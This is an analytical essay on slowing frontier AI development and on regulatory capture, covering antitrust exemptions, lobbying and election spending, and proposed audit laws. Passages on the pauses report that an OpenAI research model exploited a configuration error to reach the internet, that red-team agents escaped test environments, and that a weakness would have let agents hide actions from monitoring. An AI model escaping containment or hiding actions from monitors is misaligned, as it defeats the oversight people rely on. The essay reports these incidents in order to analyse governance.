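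Infobae reported that Amodei calls some of the coordination he wants "legally challenging" and wants the US government to provide an antitrust exemption so that competitors can talk. The Justice Department could help by stating that it would not prosecute, but that wouldn't stop private lawsuits or bind the next administration. A dependable exemption would have to come from Congress or rest on a power Congress has already granted. The Defense Production Act, for example, gives companies an antitrust defence for carrying out certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises.

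A useful exemption would have to settle at least the following:

- *What the companies may agree.* It could cover waiting periods, capability limits and the sharing of safety results. It should exclude prices, wages, customers and ordinary product plans.
- *Who supervises them.* An agency should approve each agreement, attend the meetings and publish a record with only the trade secrets removed.
- *Who may join.* New developers should be able to take part on the same terms, and the limits should not apply to companies far below the frontier.
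- *Whom it protects them from.* It would have to cover private plaintiffs and state governments as well as federal prosecutors.
- *When it ends.* An expiry date of perhaps two years would make Congress look at whether the companies had slowed down for safety or simply stopped competing.

An American antitrust exemption would not bind the European Commission, which can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for cartels that affect the European market. The companies would need clearance in Europe too.

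A law that orders every developer to wait avoids most of the antitrust risk, because companies that obey a regulator are not conspiring with each other. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation. This legal advantage is one of the best reasons to prefer Amodei's five principles to his earlier plan for coordination between companies. The antitrust exemption would be most useful as a stopgap while Congress decides.

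### China might not follow

The most common objection to slowing down is still the one Amodei accepted in January, that if American developers slow down and Chinese developers do not, the United States loses its lead and the world still gets the same technology.

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei writes in his second essay that American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A single 90-day delay could therefore use up a quarter to a half of the lead. If each generation of models took 90 days longer and China did not slow down, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations. This is the worst case, since the proposed wait does not stop developers from working with their older models.

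Amodei wants to slow China down by other means. He proposes stopping the export of chips and chip-making equipment to China, blocking Chinese remote access to data centres, protecting model weights and research secrets, and cracking down on distillation, the training of a new model on a stronger model's answers. The National reports that he asked Congress to pass the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act for this purpose.

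This is a strong reply for the next year or two. Much of what a Chinese developer could gain from an American pause depends on American chips or secrets, and a pause spent improving security would make the secrets harder to steal. But the policy works against his third step, because like Pax Silica it makes China less willing to cooperate, and it gives China a reason to build its own supply chain. The two countries are probably closer to a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt, and nobody can punish either of them. American pacing therefore has to be short enough, or have small enough downsides, to be worthwhile even if China does nothing.

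Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. If Amodei thinks it would, his real objection is that China might not join, and diplomacy could remove that objection. If he thinks it wouldn't, he must believe the benefits of AI outweigh the risk of continuing, and he should defend that view directly.

### Slowing down delays the benefits

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, a great many people would die because of a one-year delay, without having had a say in it.

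Pachocki raises a second drawback of slowing development. He thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI, such as systems that protect infrastructure and catch rogue agents in real time. In the same passage, which Willison (2026) posted in September, he warned that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

How much delay is worth accepting depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years, and a catastrophe at the start would destroy all of them. Waiting one year would lose about 2% of the total, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a year of safety research could halve it should strongly favour the delay, while someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that the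 research would barely reduce it, should oppose it. This calculation leaves out a lot, including the people who would die because of the delay or in a catastrophe, but it shows that expecting large benefits is not in itself an argument against delay, because larger benefits also mean that a catastrophe would destroy more.

Slowing development also leaves existing models available. Hospitals and laboratories are still learning to use them, so delaying more advanced models would postpone only some of AI's benefits.

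### Pacing might be too weak

Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by writing, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. His bill with Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison, according to Stoll in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*.

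In the prisoner's dilemma, the bill relies on a huge penalty. If the penalty is 50 in the units used above, waiting is the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds 2%. The ban could therefore work in the United States even if inspectors were fairly bad at detecting violations, though it would not deter a developer abroad.

Supporters of a ban argue that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a 90-day wait before each step only postpones the loss of control. Amodei says that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes it can be built safely, or how he would notice if he were wrong.

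The best reply is that the fifth principle already contains a conditional ban, since the agency can refuse to let anyone train superintelligence if no developer can meet the safety standard for it. But the bill would require Congress to change the law before anyone could build superintelligence, while Amodei's plan would let an agency approve it, perhaps under heavy pressure from companies and the president. People who distrust such an agency have good reason to prefer the bill's ban.

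The definition of superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is a bigger problem than the bill's severity. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That is close to the usual definition of AGI and far below what most researchers mean by superintelligence. Jensen Huang already thinks AGI is here, and if a court agreed with him, the ban could cover models that millions of people use every day. The summary's second test, whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is much closer to the sponsors' stated fear. A ban based on that test alone would be easier to defend, although testers would need a safe way to measure that ability.

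### Open models could escape

Anyone can download an open model, so a rule about how its developer uses it doesn't restrain anyone else. If Meta, for example, published a much stronger model on the day it finished training, every rival could use it to build a successor while Meta was still in the waiting period. A law could prevent this by requiring developers to keep a model's weights private until the waiting period was over and the model had passed its tests.

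This would work only for developers the law covers. Anthropic's June framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A developer that gives its models away may earn very little from them, and as training gets cheaper, it could build something dangerous for less than $1 billion. The revenue and spending tests spare small companies a lot of paperwork, but they should not apply to a model whose measured abilities are above the limit.

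Foreign open models are harder to deal with. American law could forbid large American developers to use a new foreign model in their own research for 90 days, and embedded evaluators could check that they complied. The ban would matter only if the model were stronger than anything the Americans already had, which is unlikely while Chinese developers are behind. While that lasts, pacing at the frontier would still give researchers more time with the strongest models. It would do much less to prevent misuse, because an American waiting period can't recall a model that a foreign developer has already published.

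## Regulatory capture and conflicts of interest

Companies wrote many of the proposals for pacing AI, and some would help the company that wrote them. Anthropic's plan would make Anthropic wait between generations of models, but it would also cut off the company's Chinese rivals from American chips. A rule that benefits the company proposing it may still be good, so governments need a way to tell useful advice from an attempt to shape the law in the company's own favor.

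### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a government has not been captured if it writes a bad law through its own mistakes, or if it passes a good law because a company asked for it.

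Lobbying is an attempt to influence policy, while capture is one possible result. Suppose a maker of smoke alarms campaigns for a law requiring an alarm in every home. The company will sell more alarms and fewer people will die in fires, so this is ordinary lobbying and probably good advice. If the company persuades officials to require its own patented sensor when cheaper ones work as well, it has captured the rule.

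The economist George Stigler described a narrower kind of capture in 1971, in which established companies seek strict rules, such as licences, to keep out competitors. Most people who accuse AI companies of capture mean this kind, according to Wei and colleagues, but companies can also capture policy by weakening a rule or its enforcement. A much broader definition, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process through which special interests affect state intervention. It would include the smoke-alarm law, so it does not distinguish capture from advice.

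The definition used by Wei and colleagues also has a weakness, because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts they interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most interviews. Someone who cares mainly about innovation may see a licensing law as a sign of capture, while someone who cares mainly about safety may see the lack of one as a sign of capture.

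Researchers also disagree about how capture works. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) contrasts early models, in which agencies protect an industry in return for political support, with later ones, in which companies trade information and other resources for influence. The difference affects the remedy, because ethics rules and limits on donations can discourage trading in favours but do little for an honest official who has no source of information besides the companies.

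### What experts told researchers

Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, funders and people at think tanks, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a general-purpose AI developer. They showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

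Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in nine. The social or expert status of company figures and influence over the media each came up in seven.

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none at all, than about rules that keep out competitors. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and one of them said barriers to entry hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

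The study is small, and people outside the companies may be quicker to see capture than people inside them. It measures how often experts mention a channel of influence, which may differ from how well that channel works. The experts spoke before any developer had proposed aviation-style testing, so they might worry more about barriers to entry now.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 249 instances of capture mechanisms and calls on policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* lists retaliation against whistleblowers and lawmakers among the tactics, along with political donations and officials who own shares in companies they regulate. These are serious conflicts of interest, but the count also includes breaches of copyright, privacy and labour law. Breaking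 a law is regulatory capture only if the company also persuades the government to change the law or ignore the breach.

### Five channels of influence

Companies can *set the agenda* before anyone drafts a bill. They tell officials that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, or run workshops on which harms to worry about. One congressional expert told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know far more than anyone else and groups without engineers cannot follow. Companies can also publish their own safety practices for legislators to copy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign AI rules by an American think tank, found that the most ambitious state bills had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Successful agenda-setting would produce this pattern, though legislators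 may also have preferred rules that somebody had already tried.

A company that supplies the only data gains power because nobody can contradict it. Services Australia, for example, learned from OpenAI that it had been broken into. Companies can also withhold awkward facts, and experts in the interview study cited how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, campaign groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. University comments cited about eight times as many research articles as business comments did. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical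 evidence, at least in public comments.

A citation count doesn't show whether the evidence was good or whether the regulator used it. A company may also save its best evidence for private meetings. Tran and colleagues point out that firms' thin sourcing is inconsistent with their calls for "evidence-based policymaking". Trade associations, which usually speak for the same firms, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the firms did, so companies may leave the sourcing to them.

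Staff who move between government and AI companies give the companies contacts and inside knowledge. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. These cases look bad, but governments also need people who have worked on frontier models. A waiting period before people may work on matters involving their former employer seems better than a ban on hiring them.

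Funding research can shape what academics study, even if nobody tells them what to find. University researchers often need a company's money or computing power to work on large models. Companies can also promote academics who already agree with them, without anyone being dishonest. Tran and colleagues found that 64% of businesses' citations to their own research articles were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. Preprints are normal in AI research and some are excellent, but a regulator should have an independent expert check them.

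*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that industries facing regulation have often called for more evidence to delay it, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. Calls for evidence can also be sincere. Anthropic argued in 2023 and 2024 that it was too early for detailed AI laws, and later asked for binding ones. Officials can guard against delay by asking what evidence would be enough and who will collect it.

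*Spending on politics* is the easiest channel to measure, because American law requires companies to report much of it.

### Lobbying in Brussels and Washington

While the EU was negotiating the AI Act in 2023, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry, according to Wei and colleagues. Companies tried to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its compute thresholds so that it would cover fewer advanced models. OpenAI had also sent European regulators a white paper that suggested a narrow reading of "high-risk" for general-purpose systems. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites this white paper as an example of regulatory capture, but it shows only that OpenAI tried to influence regulators. The final Act imposed duties on general-purpose models, so the companies got less than they wanted.

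AI companies' lobbying in the United States has grown quickly. Anthropic reported spending $2.11 million on federal lobbying for July to September 2026, Nvidia $2.15 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a company record. The three total $5.79 million, less than the headline's figure of $7.5 million, which comes from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. The companies also used different accounting methods, so small differences between their figures mean little.

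Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Including the third quarter, the totals are about $5.6 million and $3.8 million. In the third quarter of 2023, Anthropic's first year as a registered lobbyist, it spent at least $50,000, while Meta spent $5.1 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). The AI developers have caught up with some of the older technology companies. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021 and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

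OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity testing and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. Anthropic lobbied on a chip export bill, among other issues. Nvidia also lobbied on export controls, which affect how many chips it can sell. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry.

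### The 2026 elections

Much more AI money went into elections than into lobbying. Two networks of political committees backed opposite sides in the November midterms. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Prominent funders | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
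| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million Public First Action had raised. Anthropic's share would be about $40 million, or seven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

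Public First, which wanted more AI regulation, reported spending more on the midterms than its rival Leading the Future, although Leading the Future had raised more money, $125 million according to Scripps News. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was therefore wrong about the elections when he complained, in remarks Infobae reported in October, that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation.

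Leading the Future's 85% success rate partly reflects its support for many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. It spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points.

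Both networks spent most of their money in primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that The Intercept counted $50.7 million in primary spending by late October and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Money may go further in a primary, where fewer people vote and many don't know the candidates. The AI industry was also unpopular by November, when two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good.

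Campaign spending doesn't guarantee a politician's support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. But opponents of federal regulation need fewer allies than its supporters do. A bill has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto, so a minority can block it.

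Public First's victories create a conflict of interest too. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, will enter the House with help from Public First, which Anthropic funds, and they may vote on rules for Anthropic. Both supported regulation before the group backed them, so its support probably didn't change their opinions, but it did help bring people with those opinions into Congress.

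### Anthropic's proposed law

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) is a proposal for testing frontier models. It would cover developers that train models above 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

Covered developers would test their models for the four dangers in Amodei's aviation-style plan. They would publish a safety framework, a risk report every six months, and a document describing each major new model. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days.

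Under Anthropic's proposal, each developer would hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish a review. Anthropic recognises that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, especially in high-stakes cases. Because this step is optional, a legislature could adopt the proposal and still let each company choose its own evaluator.

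Another option, meant to prevent government overreach, would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. The agency would need a specific violation, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that the model was too dangerous. This makes the choice of evaluator more important, because the agency could do very little if a friendly but qualified evaluator found nothing wrong. Assigning evaluators at random would fix much of this problem, and should be required if the agency's powers are so narrow.

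Several clauses would cost Anthropic money or expose it to lawsuits:

- Obeying the federal law would not protect a developer from liability under state law.
- Congress would override state laws only if it passed a rigorous regime of its own, and then only on the same narrow subjects.
- Penalties would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.
- Evaluators could publicly criticise the developer's conduct, and employees could report dangers without retaliation.

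Other clauses in the proposal would help Anthropic. It already publishes risk reports and a safety framework, so it would have less new work to do than a rival that doesn't. Developers could report distillation of their models to the government and to one another, which would help protect Anthropic's products as well as public safety. The proposal also asks for antitrust exemptions so that companies can share information about threats, and for public money, which Anthropic could apply for, to fund partnerships between AI developers and biodefence researchers.

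Anthropic's definition of an incident is also convenient for developers. Loss of control of a model would count only if it caused death or bodily injury, so OpenAI's break-in at Medicare would probably not have qualified. Anthropic wrote the definition before the public knew about the break-in, and may have wanted to spare the agency trivial reports. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July House bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, counts any loss of control of a frontier model. Legislators should prefer the broader wording, since a harmless failure can be an early sign of a dangerous problem.

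### How California's laws compare

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for auditors who choose to seek official status as "independent verification organizations". Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and, from 2029, allows only registered auditors to carry out the audits it covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that they would create a separate Californian regime before national and international standards were ready.

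Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the Assembly bill, said the public couldn't expect industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But neither law requires developers to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Developers that have one may be able to reduce their legal liability if their AI causes harm.

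California's rules are easier on developers than Anthropic's proposal, which would make evaluation compulsory and give no legal protection in return, but they are stricter about auditors. Auditors may not examine a company if a financial, business or other interest would be likely to impair their objectivity, and they may not check their own earlier work. They must keep their audit records for ten years. Anyone who had major responsibility at the company for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. A good law would combine the compulsory evaluation Anthropic proposes with California's rules on who may do the evaluating.

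On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. He is also considering placing the verification organisations inside frontier companies.

### Who can afford to comply

Anthropic does not estimate what its proposal would cost. Suppose that testing, reports, lawyers and outside evaluators cost every covered developer $50 million a year, whatever its size.

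| Annual revenue | Cost of compliance | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $50 million | 10% |
| $5 billion | $50 million | 1% |
| $50 billion | $50 million | 0.1% |

Complying with a safety law might cost the smallest company its whole profit but barely affect the largest. The law can therefore protect established companies even if nobody intended it to.

The usual reply is that thresholds exempt small companies. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, from 2025, suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million for a lighter set of duties. Anthropic has since raised the threshold fivefold, which helps small firms and is an unlikely move for a company trying to keep out startups.

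Thresholds don't help a challenger that has just become large enough to compete. A developer with $499 million in revenue would pay nothing for compliance, but once it crossed the threshold, it would need about $550 million in revenue to have as much left after compliance costs. It might delay growing or sell itself to a larger company. WIRED doubted Fernandez's claim because a competitive frontier model now requires billions of dollars, so a handful of startups could meet the thresholds.

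A startup with only $200 million in revenue would be covered if it spent $1 billion a year on research. Compliance would cost it 25% of its revenue but only 5% of its research budget. This is a real handicap, but probably a small one compared with the cost of chips, so it seems unlikely to decide who can build frontier models.

Governments could reduce the disadvantage to smaller companies by charging for evaluations in proportion to revenue. A fee of 0.1% would be $500,000 for a company with $500 million in revenue and $50 million for one with $50 billion. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, which could collect fees this way. The fund would also prevent evaluators from depending on the individual companies they check.

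### Two accusations of self-interest

Critics of safety laws say that the companies asking for them want to protect their lead. Some evidence supports this. One expert in the interview study thought that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to pay for them too. Anthropic also wants restrictions on chip exports and distillation, which would hurt its Chinese competitors. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that the company backed a plan in the state to make large developers hire outside evaluators every four months.

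Google and OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts plan, although both could easily afford it. If strict rules mainly protected large companies, the two would probably have supported it. Anthropic's refusal to ask for legal immunity is also hard to explain as a plan to keep out startups.

The companies and investors who oppose regulation have interests of their own. Nvidia profits from selling chips and would lose customers under an export ban or a cap on compute. Andreessen and Horowitz are among the largest investors in AI companies, whose value might fall if the government could block a new model. Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, because the people making them would benefit from weaker rules.

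OpenAI has asked for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, but it also wants Congress to override many state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's framework for describing this override in far more detail than how models would be measured, what thresholds would apply or who would assess them. A single national standard would save companies from following dozens of state laws, which is a reasonable aim. But if Congress blocked the state laws before the federal tests existed, developers would benefit before the public did. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that a draft House bill would block state laws on model development for three years.

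Both accusations could be true, but neither shows whether a law is good. Nvidia may be right that an export rule is badly designed, and Anthropic may be right about biological weapons. Officials should discount a company's claims most heavily when the company stands to gain from them and nobody else can check them.

### Telling capture from sincere advice

No single sign proves capture, but several together should make a legislator suspicious:

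- *The benefits to the company are precise and its duties are vague.* The Institute for Security and Technology found this pattern in OpenAI's framework.
- *The company supports the rule only while it is weak.* OpenAI backed California's optional audits and opposed evaluations every four months in Massachusetts. It had a milder explanation, since it asked Massachusetts to copy an Illinois law that requires an audit every year.
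- *The company says something different in private.* Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive behind closed doors. Governments could expose this by publishing records of meetings and any wording that companies suggest.
- *Its leaders' money contradicts its public position.* Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future while OpenAI was calling for national rules. He dropped a second gift of the same size after employees objected. He was entitled to spend his own money, but legislators could fairly ask which position OpenAI would fight for.
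- *Its views change with its fortunes.* In 2025 Anthropic called rigid government standards "especially counterproductive", according to Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025). A year later it wanted compulsory tests. Amodei explains the change by pointing to the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models. That is a reason outsiders can examine, though Anthropic had also become better able to afford the tests.
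- *Nobody without a stake agrees.* If university researchers, campaign groups and foreign regulators reach the same conclusion from their own evidence, the company's motives matter much less.

Legislators can also test why a developer supports a proposal by changing it. They could keep the duties in Anthropic's framework but assign evaluators at random, pay them from a common fund, and drop the antitrust exemptions and the funding for partnerships with developers. If Anthropic still backed the bill, that would be good evidence that it wanted the safety rules for their own sake. If it withdrew its support, legislators would know which clauses it had cared about, and they could pass the bill anyway.

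## Should one company shape the rules for everyone?

Legislators can amend Anthropic's bill, but they have no say in when Anthropic trains its next model. A single company can affect everyone else in four ways:

- *It can set an example.* Anthropic did this when it let in embedded evaluators.
- *It can propose a rule.* OpenAI did this when it suggested limits based on perplexity.
- *It can write the rule.* This happens when an understaffed regulator copies a company's guidance.
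- *It can decide for others by what it builds.* Australians never agreed to the risk that an OpenAI agent would break into Medicare.

A company needs little justification to set an example or propose a law, because rivals can ignore the example and legislators can reject the proposal. It needs much more to write a rule that others must obey, or to build something whose dangers they can't avoid.

### The case for letting one company lead

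People who want a company to lead often argue that someone has to move first. In a stag hunt, a developer will hold back only if it expects its rivals to, so one company's restraint can reassure the others, and legislators can learn from what it tries. But the first mover doesn't have to be a company. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, before most of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework.

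Supporters also argue that a leader's good practices spread, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top." He says that rivals adopt these practices to compete for recruits, that customers and the media sometimes add to the pressure, and that people underestimate these effects because nobody coordinates them. Mowshowitz likes this dynamic but suspects that what applicants tell companies is partly false. Applicants who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever the company is known for, so its rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about it.

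Some practices also spread more easily than others. Companies give up much less by letting in evaluators than by falling behind. Altman matched Amodei's evaluator pledge in September, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". But neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India pointed out, and Google DeepMind did not endorse a slowdown.

The last part of the case is that costly restraint shows good faith. Any company can make a promise, so giving up money is more convincing, but only if a careless company wouldn't give up as much. Suppose looking responsible is worth $1 billion to any developer, because it makes hiring easier and regulation milder. A delay that costs $200 million then proves nothing, since a careless company would pay that much for the reputation. A delay that costs $3 billion is better evidence, because only a company that valued the extra safety at $2 billion or more would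 choose it.

### What OpenAI's pause cost

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped their isolated test areas, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws they had used.

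OpenAI has said that the pause came at a "real competitive cost" but has not given a figure.

 

An earlier pause is little help in estimating the cost of a new one. In August, OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" when it paused part of its training for two weeks. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but their estimate leaves out the lost training time. If a developer has a three-month lead over its nearest rival, 11 days is about 12% of that lead.

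The pause is also weak evidence of good faith. A model had just got past OpenAI's security, and a company that cared only about its own property and reputation might well have paused to fix that.

Rivals did not visibly follow OpenAI in pausing training. This isn't surprising, since the pause was short and the faulty configuration was OpenAI's own. Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models about two weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

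Outsiders could confirm very little. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published a pilot review from earlier in the year, which found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The easiest result to check was a flaw that OpenAI found in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, because Brotli's developers published a record of it.

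### What Anthropic's delay cost

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not start pretraining its next models until January. It had planned to begin in November, so the delay is six weeks or more, and the company might extend it. He said that no incident had caused the delay. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

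Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also quotes him as writing of "costly delays" to launches, but the reports give no amount.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that shares in Anthropic, which had listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The company was worth roughly $1.3 trillion, so a 7% rise would add about $90 billion. The delay may not have caused the rise, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But if investors thought caution was good for business,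 the delay is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives than it would have been if the share price had fallen.

Anthropic's staffing changes are more convincing. It has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior people who lead work on making its models more capable. The company loses their work on new models while they are away, although better security also protects its trade secrets.

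Outsiders can't easily tell how long the delay really is, because large training runs can fall behind schedule for ordinary reasons and outsiders don't know how firm the November date was. METR's team inside Anthropic is better placed to check. Anthropic's 14-day wait is even harder to verify because it depends on how employees use the new model.

It is too early to say whether rivals will follow. OpenAI published its call for shared limits on the same day, but it cited its September pause and did not announce a new one. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, had just told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He gave the interview before Anthropic's announcement, but his remark doesn't suggest that the company wants to slow down.

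### Does staying in front speed up the race?

Amodei admits that the Race to the Top involves a "real tension". A company has more influence if it leads, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages its rivals to do both. He thinks this is a bad deal if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

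Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and some argue that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day it went public. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

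A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *s* be the share of the risk that the leader's example removes, and let *a* be the proportion by which the faster race raises whatever risk is left. The leader makes the world safer only if:

(1 − s) × (1 + a) < 1

If the example removes 20% of the risk, the strategy fails once the faster race raises the remaining risk by more than 25%. With a starting risk of 10%, the example cuts it to 8%, and a 25% increase brings it back to 10%. Nobody has measured either effect, so people who agree on the formula can still reach opposite conclusions.

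Anthropic's best reply is that *a* should count only the acceleration that would not have happened without Anthropic. Google would probably be racing anyway, since it has its own chips, researchers and money. But Anthropic is one of the few companies at the frontier, so it is hard to believe its effect is close to zero.

Amodei also concedes that a company can still get others to raise their standards when it isn't in the lead, though it has less influence. A developer that cared mostly about setting an example could therefore choose to stay a little behind the frontier, losing some influence and a good deal of revenue. Anthropic has good commercial reasons to want the lead, so it is a poor judge of whether the lead is necessary.

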